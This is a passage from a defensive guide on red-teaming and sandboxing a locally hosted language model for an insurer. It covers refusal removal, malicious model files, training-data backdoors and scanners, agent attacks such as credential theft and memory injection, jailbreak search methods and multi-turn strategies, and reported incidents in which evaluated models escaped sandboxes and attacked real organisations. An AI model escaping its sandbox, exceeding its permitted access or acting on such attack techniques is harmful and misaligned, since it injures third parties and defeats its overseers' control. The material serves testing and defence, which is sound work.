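The effect also depends on the model. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested AWQ and another method, GPTQ. The share of safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with AWQ and 78.7% with GPTQ, while the share from Gemma-7B-Instruct rose slightly with both. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

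### Models with their refusals removed

Some people deliberately remove a model's refusals through abliteration, which edits a few parts of the weights and takes little computing power and no further training. Many models altered this way are available on Hugging Face, and a department could download one because it refuses fewer legitimate requests.

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested whether newer models resist abliteration better. He edited five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model, and sent every edited model 972 harmful prompts. With the established methods, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 above. With a newer method, it ranged from 26 below to 34 above. Young ran the newer method only once per model, so the individual results are uncertain, but they still give the team no reason to assume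 that a recent release has kept its refusals.

The edit can also change behaviour unrelated to refusing. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave original and edited models a decision task that the originals never refused. The edit made a Gemma model less confident in its decisions and a Qwen model more confident.

### When an earlier result no longer applies

A passed test no longer counts once anyone fine-tunes, merges, edits or compresses the model, or changes its standing instructions, prompt template or tools. The new version may be just as safe, but the team has to test it to find out.

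A failed test remains useful after such changes. If a certain kind of attack worked on the original model, the team should assume that it will also work on the derived model until a test shows otherwise. If that assumption is wrong, the team will have wasted only a few probes.

### Checking files before loading them

Loading a model file can run an attacker's code. Older files for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, use Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored data, and an attacker can add commands to those instructions. The newer safetensors format holds only the weights and a description of their layout. Some models also come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the user allows it.

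The team should treat a pickle file or bundled code as an untrusted program. A scanner can read pickle instructions without executing them and flag suspicious ones, but an attacker may find a command the scanner does not recognise. Converting the weights to safetensors on an isolated, disposable machine removes the instructions.

Ollama normally uses GGUF, a format for weights and metadata that can be loaded without executing code. A malformed GGUF file can still exploit a bug in the program that reads it. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama*, a security advisory published on 5 May 2026, describes such a bug, CVE-2026-7482. A GGUF file records the size of each block of weights. When Ollama created a model from an uploaded file, it relied on the recorded size even if the file contained much less data. It then read past the end of the data into other parts of its memory, which could hold users' prompts,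 standing instructions and access keys. An attacker could retrieve this material without a password.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10 and affects versions before 0.17.1, according to the public vulnerability record quoted in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). Cyera estimates that about 300,000 servers are exposed to the internet, about twelve times insecurestack's April count, but its advisory does not explain the figure. Cyera also says Ollama is open to other machines by default, which Xu and colleagues found to be true of the Docker image but not of a direct installation. Neither point changes the insurer's situation, since office computers could already reach its server.

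The repaired version compares the stated size with the actual data before processing it, and the team can do the same for any GGUF file before loading it. The team should also check the version of the serving software, because an old server may have leaked data before the hold began. Cyera advises owners of servers that were open to the internet to replace every password and key in the server's memory, which is also sensible for an internal server that any office computer could reach.

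Updating Ollama to 0.17.1 may not be enough on Windows. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) listed the Windows updater as still unpatched on 10 May against flaws that could let an attacker run code remotely. The article recommended switching off automatic updates.

The last file to inspect is the prompt template, which arranges each conversation into the form the model learned in training. It marks where the operator's instructions end and the user's message begins. A template is often a small program, so the server must limit what it can do. Someone could alter the template to add a hidden instruction to every prompt, or only to prompts that contain a certain word. If the template is in a separate file, altering it would not change the hash of the weights. The team should compare the template with the publisher's and have a person read any differences.

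### Backdoors

Poisoned training examples of the kind NCC Group describes can give a model a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. The resulting file is well formed and contains no malicious code, so the checks above would not find the backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest model had over 20 times more clean data than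 the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

This backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach something more harmful. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. In another test, further training on clean data only slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. Fine-tuning a poisoned base model on the insurer's own material may therefore leave the backdoor in place.

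The insurer's material could also poison the model, because claimants write part of it. The risk depends on how the department used their text. The attacker in the fine-tuning experiment controlled both the request and the answer, and a claimant would have similar influence only if the model learned to reproduce the claimant's words.

A trigger can also be part of the model's surroundings. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a tool-using model that sends out login credentials only when the system date is in 2026. A tester who used an older date would see nothing wrong, so tests of a model with tools should use realistic dates and settings.

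### What backdoor scanners find and miss

Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's hidden trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still clear all of them about one time in twenty. The scanner was less reliable when the backdoor made models write insecure code in varying forms, and it may miss triggers that depend on context.

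Other tools give results that are harder to act on. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, reports that his scanner correctly labelled four of five backdoored models. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, so that label does little to help a security team distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produces prompts resembling the trigger. For one backdoored Llama-2-7B model, the top results concerned deployment, which was close to the real trigger, but none set off the backdoor. A tester would have to work out the exact trigger from these prompts.

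*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that searches a model's weights for a backdoor trigger without running the model. The method found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models much smaller than the insurer's. It was less reliable when the attacker had trained the model to evade it.

A positive result from one of these scanners justifies refusing the model or investigating further, but a negative result only makes the simpler kinds of backdoor less likely. The team should therefore record which scanner it used and which kinds of trigger the scanner can find.

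### The insurer's identity record

In the invented example, the employee who built the server still has the original download and the training script. The script shows that he fine-tuned the model on past claims, merged the changes into the base model and compressed the result to 4 bits. The team uses a fingerprint to compare the held model with the original, inspects the held model's files and completes this record.

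| Item | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | An open-weight chat model with 8 billion parameters | The original download has the publisher's hash, and the fingerprint matches |
| Changes | Fine-tuned on past claims, including claimants' text, then compressed to 4 bits | Training script |
| Weight file | GGUF, with correct block sizes and a newly recorded hash | File check |
| Template | Identical to the publisher's | Direct comparison |
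| Standing instructions | One paragraph about summarising claims | Copy from the server |
| Tool | Reads claims records; its account remains suspended | Program that connects the tool to the model |
| Serving software | Ollama, older than 0.17.1 | Version reported by the server |
| Backdoor scan | No trigger found | One scanner, limited to fixed triggers |

The server could have leaked claims data because it runs an old version of Ollama. The team replaces the tool's password and searches the server's log for signs of an attack, but finds only the employee's own uploads. It also discards the safety scores that the publisher reported for the 16-bit original, since both the fine-tuning and the compression make them invalid. The publisher notes that the original sometimes complied with requests it should have refused when they were set in a fictional story, so the team puts that attack first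 on its list of probes.

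## Building the sandbox

A sandbox lets the team attack the insurer's model without putting claimants' data at risk. It also has to resemble the real deployment, or the results will not apply there. These aims conflict because each real system the team connects makes the test more realistic but also gives a successful attack something to damage.

### Three designs

The team can copy the model's weights into a separate environment, test the running service in quarantine, or test a provider's model through a separate account.

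| Design | Isolation | Fidelity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | Strongest, because the copy shares nothing with the original server | High if the team also copies the template, settings and standing instructions | A second machine with enough memory, and time to rebuild the service |
| Running service in quarantine | Depends on the quarantine segment; the machine still holds real files and passwords | Highest for the model and its software, though its real tools must stay disconnected | Little equipment, but the service stays offline during the tests |
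| Provider's model through a separate account | Under the provider's control; every probe leaves the organisation | Good if the settings match, but the provider can change the model or its filters | A fee for each prompt, and time to get permission |

Testing a copy is usually the best choice for an unregistered server because the team can destroy the copy afterwards. Wiping the original would erase its owner's work and any evidence of an earlier attack. Testing in place suits a product whose model the team cannot extract, such as an assistant inside a vendor's appliance. If a provider does not release the weights, the team has to test the model through an account with the provider.

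A copy may differ from the original because somebody overlooked a setting. To check, the team can turn off random word choice on both servers, send them the same ordinary prompts, and compare the answers. Different hardware may change an occasional word, but a wrong template usually produces obviously different answers.

### Permission to test hosted models

A provider that receives hundreds of hostile prompts from one customer may suspend the account. Testing through a separate account makes a suspension less likely to interrupt the organisation's working applications, and keeps the test's keys, charges and logs apart from those of the applications.

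The provider's terms determine whether the team may attack the model; having an account is not enough. Terms differ between companies and change over time, so the team should check the current version for rules on adversarial testing and for content that is forbidden even in a test. If the terms require approval or do not mention testing, the team should get written permission before sending any probes. When a cloud company resells another developer's model, both companies' terms may apply. Neither company can permit an attack on a third party's service that the model uses.

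AI developers' arrangements with specialist testers suggest what a written permission should cover. OpenAI (2026) lists the points it is reviewing for outside tests, including scope, internet access, isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets similar conditions for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. These conditions do not apply to customers who use its models with the safeguards in place.

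### What the environment needs

The test harness is the program that sends the probes and stores the answers. The sandbox should have no outbound route except to the harness. If the harness opens every connection, the machine running the model never needs to open one. The team should install all software before sealing the sandbox. Otherwise, the sandbox would need a connection to a package server, and a flaw in that server could open a way out.

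The sandbox should contain no production credentials. Microsoft recommends giving an agent's functions short-lived access tokens that cover only what each function needs. In a sandbox, these tokens should give access only to the simulated tools, so that they are useless to an attacker who steals them.

A simulated tool accepts the same requests as the real one and returns invented data. It should also return realistic errors, because a model may try something else when a request fails. If the real tool can send a payment or delete a file, the simulated one reports success and records the request without carrying it out.

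The team plants markers, which are strings that appear nowhere else, in the invented records, the standing instructions and the fake credentials. Each place gets a different marker, so if one turns up in an answer that should not contain it, the team knows that the model leaked something and where it came from. A model can also leak a record by paraphrasing or encoding it, so the absence of a marker does not prove that nothing leaked.

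Limits on computing power and time stop a model that repeats itself endlessly from blocking the test. They also reduce the risk from capable agents. In an incident described below, OpenAI found that some agents tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort on a task. But a limit that is too low can cut off an answer before the harmful part, so the harness should mark incomplete answers instead of counting them as refusals.

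The harness should store its logs outside the sandbox, where neither the model nor malicious code in its files can alter them. Access to the logs should be restricted because they will contain working attacks. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on outside testing services, argues that every evaluation should also leave a record of its configuration. If somebody finds a fault in the test environment months later, the record shows which results the fault affected.

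The team should reset the model's conversation and any stored memory between probes. Otherwise, text left behind by one successful attack could change the result of the next probe. After the run, the team destroys the environment, including disk snapshots, and keeps the logs and configuration.

### Red Hat's experiment with a model that refuses nothing

In May 2026, Red Hat published a test of how well these controls work when the model does not resist attacks. Its engineer Roy Belio set up OpenClaw, an agent program, on the company's platform. He wrote 15 probes in six attack categories for garak, an open-source red-teaming program, and sent 91 prompts at each of three levels of control.

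Belio first needed a model that would attempt the attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack prompt, so using them would have hidden any weakness in the platform. Qwen3-80B complied with 83% of the prompts from one probe, which he considered too few. He chose an abliterated version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which refused none.

At level 0, the agent had full use of its tools, which ran in a container that also held 22 sensitive settings, including access keys. Level 1 moved the tools to a separate container without those settings and restricted its network connections. Level 2 added a classifier that screened prompts for injection attacks before they reached the model.

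| Attack category | Success at level 0 | Success at level 1 | Success at level 2 | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% | Separate container |
| Taking over the cluster, the group of machines running the platform | 40% | 0% | 0% | Network rule |
| Hiding instructions in an encoding | 56% | 11% | 0% | Classifier |
| Escaping the sandbox | 50% | 38% | 0% | Classifier |
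| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% | No single control |
| Planting instructions in the agent's memory | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% | Nothing |

The result for credentials is the most convincing because the separate container held none to steal, however an attacker worded the prompt. The classifier depends much more on wording. It recognised attempts to override the agent's instructions but let through a plain request to read a system file and send it to an outside server.

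None of the controls stopped the memory attacks, since an agent is supposed to write to its own memory. The success rates for these attacks rose after Belio added the classifier, but probably by chance. Red Hat does not give the number of prompts per probe, but 91 prompts over 15 probes average about six each, so one extra success would raise a probe's rate by about 17 percentage points. Red Hat was also testing its own products, although it reported their failures as well as their successes.

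The separate container ran with full administrative privileges, a weakness these figures don't show. All eight of Belio's attempts to gain those privileges from the agent's ordinary user account failed. He attributes this to how the remote-login program SSH separates its sessions, but warns against relying on that separation. He would have preferred to run the tools in a small virtual machine, but the cloud service did not support one.

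The network rule also failed to limit DNS lookups to the cluster, as intended. It allowed lookups to any server, and Belio used them to send a file's contents to a public one. Selecting the cluster's DNS servers by label fixed this, but naming their address in the rule did not, because the platform translates the address before it checks the rule. Even with the fix, data can leave if those servers forward lookups for outside names. A sandbox that communicates only with its harness can run without DNS.

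Belio recommends testing the model's behaviour first, then the infrastructure with a model that cooperates. The insurer needs to test the held model to measure its attack success rate, but a model that doesn't refuse requests would be better for finding faults in the sandbox.

### Proving the isolation before the first probe

A firewall rule may not work as the team intended, so the team also has to test what the network actually allows. From inside the sandbox, it tries to reach places that should be unreachable and checks that every attempt fails. It should make these attempts from the same container and user account as the model, because another account may have different access.

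The attempts should include:

- a public address, over both IPv4 and IPv6, the older and newer internet addressing systems;
- a DNS lookup of an outside name;
- the production database and a few ordinary office machines;
- the cloud provider's metadata service, which can hand credentials to any program on a virtual machine;
- any shared server for software packages, backups or logs.

A failed attempt to connect out of the sandbox is weak evidence of isolation if the target was offline or the command had a typo. The team should therefore confirm that the same attempts succeed from a machine with access, and look for the blocked attempts in the firewall's log. Data can leave without a reply coming back, so one target should be an outside server that the team controls and can check for incoming data.

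For cyber evaluations, Anthropic asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic prefers to run this exercise inside a second sandbox. Having the model test its own sandbox makes sense if it has strong hacking skills, but a scripted set of connection attempts will find more weaknesses than a small model that summarises claims. The harness can run the script before each session and block the session if any forbidden connection succeeds.

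### Evaluations that reached real organisations

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found that in six of them models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but the environment was connected. Neither company noticed the incidents until the review, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed them either.

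OpenAI reported in August that its models had also reached the internet from Irregular's environment. One of them exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model did similar damage during tests with Irregular.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to one evaluation scenario. Irregular's staff had checked that the fictional company name was not in use but missed the real domain. The company now plans to document each setup with its customers and recheck it before every run. It says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the company did not give the total number of incidents, which makes the rate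 hard to check.

If the rate is right, someone who read 100 random transcripts would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding an incident. A single connection attempt from inside the environment could have revealed the open route before the first run.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, deliberately gave models internet access in a test of 122 runs so that they would work under the same conditions as a human attacker. According to Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, AISI found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. OpenAI says the prompt told the models which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour.

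*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated. Models still escaped through previously unknown flaws in a package service that the sandbox shared with other systems, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face. A connection test can find a route left open, but not an unknown flaw in a service that the sandbox is allowed to reach. OpenAI was not running its monitors on these evaluations. The company says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

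A sandbox therefore needs several barriers, so that one mistake does not connect it to the internet, and a monitor that can stop a run. Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment. It now also has a classifier that blocks suspected escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI is redesigning its networks so that compromising one service does not give an attacker internet access. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that an open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asks organisations to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default.

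The insurer's model is unlikely to find its own way out of a sandbox, because it is far less capable than the models in these incidents and nobody will ask it to break into anything. But malicious code in a model's files could still use an open route, so the insurer needs the same connection checks.

### Fidelity

Testing the weights alone leaves out the system prompt, documents and tools that the deployed model uses, so it can make that model look more or less dangerous than it is.

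The bare model may look worse because nothing tells it what to refuse. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during a hacking evaluation. That rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. This was one company's test of one behaviour, so the insurer cannot assume that its own paragraph of standing instructions will help as much.

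The bare model may also look safer because attacks can't reach it through documents and tools. In Red Hat's experiment, moving the tools to another container cut credential theft to zero without any change to the model.

Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. This is reasonable when the aim is to measure hacking ability, but it hardly applies to a claims assistant whose one tool can only read records. If a model browses the web in normal use, the team can give it copies of web pages stored inside the sandbox.

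The team should base its admission decision on tests of the complete configuration it would admit. This may differ from the configuration it found, for instance if the serving software needs an update. Testing the bare model is also useful for comparing it with others in its class. If an attack fails on the bare model but succeeds on the complete configuration, the team should look for the fault in the instructions, documents or tools.

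Precautions can reduce fidelity too. Anthropic advises evaluators to state a test's limits in the prompt, for example by telling the model not to use the internet. Adding such a line to the insurer's standing instructions would change the configuration being tested, so in that case the network has to enforce the limits. Some models can distinguish tests from real use, although the models in Anthropic's incidents sometimes got this wrong.

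### The insurer's sandbox

In the invented example, the security team copies the model and leaves the original server in quarantine as evidence. The team specifies the sandbox as follows.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Machine | A disposable virtual machine on a separate host |
| Model | The 4-bit weight file and template, with hashes that match the identity record |
| Serving software | A current version of Ollama, because the insurer would not admit the old one |
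| Standing instructions | The original paragraph, plus a marker in the form of a reference number |
| Network | The harness can connect to the model; the machine cannot open any connection |
| Claims tool | A simulation with 500 invented claims, whose free-text fields the testers can edit |
| Markers in the data | A different policy number in each claim, none of them in real use |
| Limits | 1,000 tokens and 60 seconds per answer, and eight hours per run |
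| Logs | On the harness's own machine, open only to the testers |
| Reset | A new conversation and the original claims data for every probe |

The simulated claims tool runs on the harness's machine. When the model needs a record, it returns a request with a claim number. The harness looks up the invented claim, sends it back and logs the exchange. The harness gives the tool the same name and description that the employee's program used, because a model uses these to decide when to call a tool.

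Before the first probe, the team tries ten forbidden connections from inside the virtual machine. Nine fail, but a lookup of an outside name succeeds because the host answers DNS requests for its virtual machines. The team turns off this service and repeats the attempts, and all ten fail. The same attempts succeed from a machine with normal access.

The team then sends 20 ordinary summary requests to both the copy and the original server, with random word choice switched off. Eighteen pairs of answers match exactly. The other two differ by a few words, which the team attributes to the newer version of Ollama. The sandbox is ready on the second of the hold's five working days.

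## Choosing and running the probes

The team lists the harms this deployment could cause and chooses probes to test for them. A claims assistant could, for example, harm a customer by giving their bank details to the wrong person. The team starts from these harms because many of the thousands of hostile prompts in public collections ask for things that hardly concern an insurer, such as instructions for making weapons, or malware, which would embarrass the company if the assistant wrote it.

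### From harms to probe categories

The invented insurer lists four harms.

| Harm | What a probe tries to bring about | Evidence in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of records | An answer with data from a claim the user did not ask about, or with the standing instructions | A planted marker in the answer, or a paraphrase of the marked text |
| Unauthorised tool call | A lookup of a claim that has nothing to do with the request | The harness's log of lookups |
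| Forbidden content | A forged document, or a summary that a claimant's hidden text has altered | The answer, compared with a summary of the clean record |
| Runaway cost | Endless text or repeated lookups | An answer that reaches the 1,000-token limit, or more than five lookups for one request |

Lookups and disclosures have separate categories because a model can fetch a record without mentioning it. This harms nobody while the tool only reads, but the same fault would matter a great deal if somebody later gave the model a tool that sends email. A wrong lookup is also easy to count by checking the harness's log for the claim number, whereas identifying forbidden content requires judging the answer.

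The team also notes who could carry out each attack. Only staff can type into the chat, so a direct probe simulates an attack by a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login. A claimant can reach the model only through the text of a claim. If the insurer opened the assistant to customers, direct probes would deserve a larger share of the plan.

Testers can take probes from a fixed library, let a program search for them, script conversations of several turns, or hide instructions in the material the model reads. These methods differ in the resources they need, and each finds failures that the others miss.

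### Fixed libraries

A library is a set of prewritten attack prompts that the harness sends unchanged. It takes few resources to run, and its results are comparable because every model receives the same prompts. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), a study of models that reason before answering, is a typical example. It used garak, the program from Red Hat's experiment, to send 35 probe variants in seven categories. Each model received every probe three times because a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

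A library finds only known weaknesses, and a model's developer may have trained the model to refuse the published prompts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' safety policies, gave NVIDIA 0% for open-ended testing by outsiders despite the company's support for garak, because garak catalogues known types of attack and the criterion required qualified experts to look for new kinds of risk. NVIDIA treats a garak scan as a top priority before it releases a model. Both positions are reasonable, since a library scan is a good first step but is not enough on its own.

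Most library prompts combine an attack method with a harmful request. To test for a harm on its own list, the insurer can often keep the method and replace the request, for example by asking for a forged repair invoice instead of malware.

### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

In an automated search, a program writes an attack, reads the model's answer and uses it to write a better attack. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard example, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). TAP uses an attacker model to write prompts and an evaluator model to assess them, and it needs no access to the target model's weights.

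The search begins with one goal, such as obtaining a forged repair invoice, and repeats five steps:

1. **Branching.** The attacker model writes several variations of each current prompt. It first reads the earlier attempts and their scores and works out what to improve.
2. **Off-topic pruning.** The evaluator removes variations that no longer ask for the same thing. A prompt about how insurers detect forged invoices, for instance, might get a full answer without achieving the goal.
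3. **Querying.** The program sends the remaining prompts to the target.
4. **Scoring.** The evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
5. **Selection.** If no answer scores 10, the program keeps the prompts with the highest scores and starts again from them.

The size of the search depends on its branching factor, width and depth. Mehrotra and colleagues set these to 4 variations per prompt, 10 prompts kept per round and 10 rounds. At these settings, the attacker writes 4 prompts in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each later round. The total is 340 if nothing succeeds, but most searches ended far sooner.

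The original results are dated because they cover models from 2023 and early 2024. TAP jailbroke GPT-4 on 90% of 50 harmful requests, using an average of 28.8 queries. PAIR, an earlier method that refines one line of attempts without branching or pruning, reached 60% with an average of 39.6 queries. TAP succeeded on 60% of requests to Claude 3 Opus but needed an average of 116.2 queries, and it succeeded on only 4% against Llama-2-7B.

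An experiment on GPT-4 Turbo tested the method with individual steps removed. The full method had a success rate of 84% and used 22.5 queries. Without branching, the success rate fell to 48%. Without off-topic pruning, it fell to 72% and the number of queries rose to 55.4. Pruning raised the success rate because off-topic prompts could otherwise fill all ten places at the selection step and push out useful ones.

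### How search methods perform on newer models

*TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested TAP and other methods on seven newer models, using 520 harmful requests. One of these methods, AutoDAN, generates new prompts from earlier ones. The paper's own method, also called TRAP, learns which kinds of attack work on a target and uses what it learned on later requests. It sends at most ten prompts per request. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each method succeeded.

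| Model | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.4 | 31.9 | 42.1 | 94.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.3 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.7 | 25.2 | 25.8 | 97.9 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 4.8 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 0.8 | 4.2 | 9.6 | 78.1 |

TAP's rates are much lower than in the original study, but the requests and the judge changed along with the models, so the drop does not measure how much models have improved.

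The table also compares the methods on unequal terms. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh gave them different numbers of queries. TRAP started with prompts that had worked before, and the judge that scored its results had also guided its search. When the researchers rescored a sample of answers with nine automated judges, no method came first under all of them.

Even so, the gap is large enough to show that one search method's failure is weak evidence that a model is resistant. A tester who ran only TAP on Qwen3-235B would have reported 7.3%, while another method reached 84.4% on the same requests.

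The most effective kind of attack also varied by model. Hiding a request in obscured text ranked first of eight kinds against DeepSeek V3.2 and last against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Presenting a request as specialist work ranked first against Mistral-7B and Qwen3-235B but sixth against Llama 4 Scout. The insurer therefore should not rely only on the kind of attack that worked best on another model.

### Evolutionary search

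TAP pursues one goal at a time and stops when it succeeds. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a search for many different failures using a limited number of prompts.

The program starts with examples from vulnerability databases and research papers. A language model writes the first prompts for each of six categories, including data theft and misuse of tools. Each round, the program alters the prompts by swapping words, rearranging sentences, changing the context or strengthening the attack. It keeps any new version that gets a worse answer or adds something different. To keep the search broad, the set of prompts must stay varied and most categories must contain at least one success.

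The main target was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With a limit of 1,000 prompts, the search found 47 failures that passed validation, 21 of them severe. AdvPrompter, another automated method, found 23 failures with the same limit. Ready-made templates found 18, three human experts found 12, and random prompts found 5. The program processed about 120 prompts a minute, so 1,000 would take under ten minutes.

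Both rules affected the results. Without the variety rule, the search found 39 failures in four categories. Without the coverage rule, it found 44, almost as many as with both rules, but in only two categories. A search can therefore produce a high total while barely exploring some categories, so the insurer should report results for each harm.

The count of 47 also depends on what the researchers accepted as a failure. In one of their examples of data theft, the model made up realistic personal details. Invented details can mislead people, but they don't disclose anyone's record. The insurer would not count such an answer as a disclosure, because it would contain no planted marker.

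The comparison with human experts is also less conclusive than it looks, because allowing both the same number of queries favours a program. A program can easily send hundreds of small variations, while a person may spend most of the time thinking about how the deployment works and send few prompts.

### A trained attacker

The attacker model in TAP is an ordinary language model given instructions. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA instead trained a model specifically for attacking, in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). They wanted it to write attacks for any goal stated in plain language, including goals absent from its training.

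The attacker was Qwen3-8B, trained on goals taken from garak's probes but not on garak's prompts. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and a checklist for judging success. Qwen3-8B then wrote attacks, and the program sent them to a target model. Another model judged the answers against the checklist. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output in the wrong format, and training made the rewarded behaviour more likely.

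The researchers trained attackers against three targets, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Mixtral-8x22B, and tested them against the first two. On goals from training, the attacker with the best validation results succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. On new goals, it succeeded 29.4% of the time, compared with 20.9%. A different attacker, trained only against Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8% on the new goals. Validation used only the training goals, so it did not identify the attacker that did best on new ones.

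The drop from 85% to 29.4% has more than one cause. A language model judged the familiar goals, while garak's programmed detectors judged the new ones. Every attacker also scored zero on some new goals because the larger model had changed the goal when it wrote the examples, so the attacks were directed at something the detector did not test for.

The insurer could make the same mistake. Suppose it asks an attacker model to "obtain private claims data", and the model writes prompts about how claims data is stored. The harness would look for policy numbers, find none and record a failed attack. A person should read a few prompts for each goal and confirm that a successful answer would trigger the check.

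Training used about 36,000 input prompts and several passes through them. That is too much work for one department's server, but it could be worthwhile for a company that tests many models. The trained attackers' successful prompts were slightly less varied on average than the untrained model's, so that company would also need a library or another search method.

### Conversations over several turns

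A chat user can respond to a refusal, so testers also need conversations in which each message builds on the last answer. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) compared single prompts with conversations on eight open-weight models, using Cisco's commercial testing product. Each model received 1,024 single prompts. In the conversations, an attacker model adapted its messages as it went, and a language model judged the outcomes.

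| Model | Single prompts: success rate | Conversations: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% |

Cisco describes the increase as two- to tenfold, although these figures show a 1.7- to 8.5-fold increase. They still show that a low success rate for single-prompt attacks can be misleading. Such attacks succeeded equally often against Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B, but attacks made over a conversation succeeded more often against Phi-4.

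Cisco credits Gemma's low rate in conversations to Google's emphasis on safety. But Gemma-3-1B, with only a billion parameters, may also be too small to keep track of a long manipulation or produce a usable harmful answer. The insurer's model has eight times as many parameters, so its team should not expect the same protection.

The attacker used five strategies: escalating gradually from harmless questions, splitting a forbidden request into innocent parts, giving the model a role to play, making the context ambiguous, and reframing the request after a refusal. Reframing was the most effective strategy against Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma, but the least effective against Mistral Large 2, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, the three weakest models overall. A test with only one strategy could therefore miss a resistant model's main weakness.

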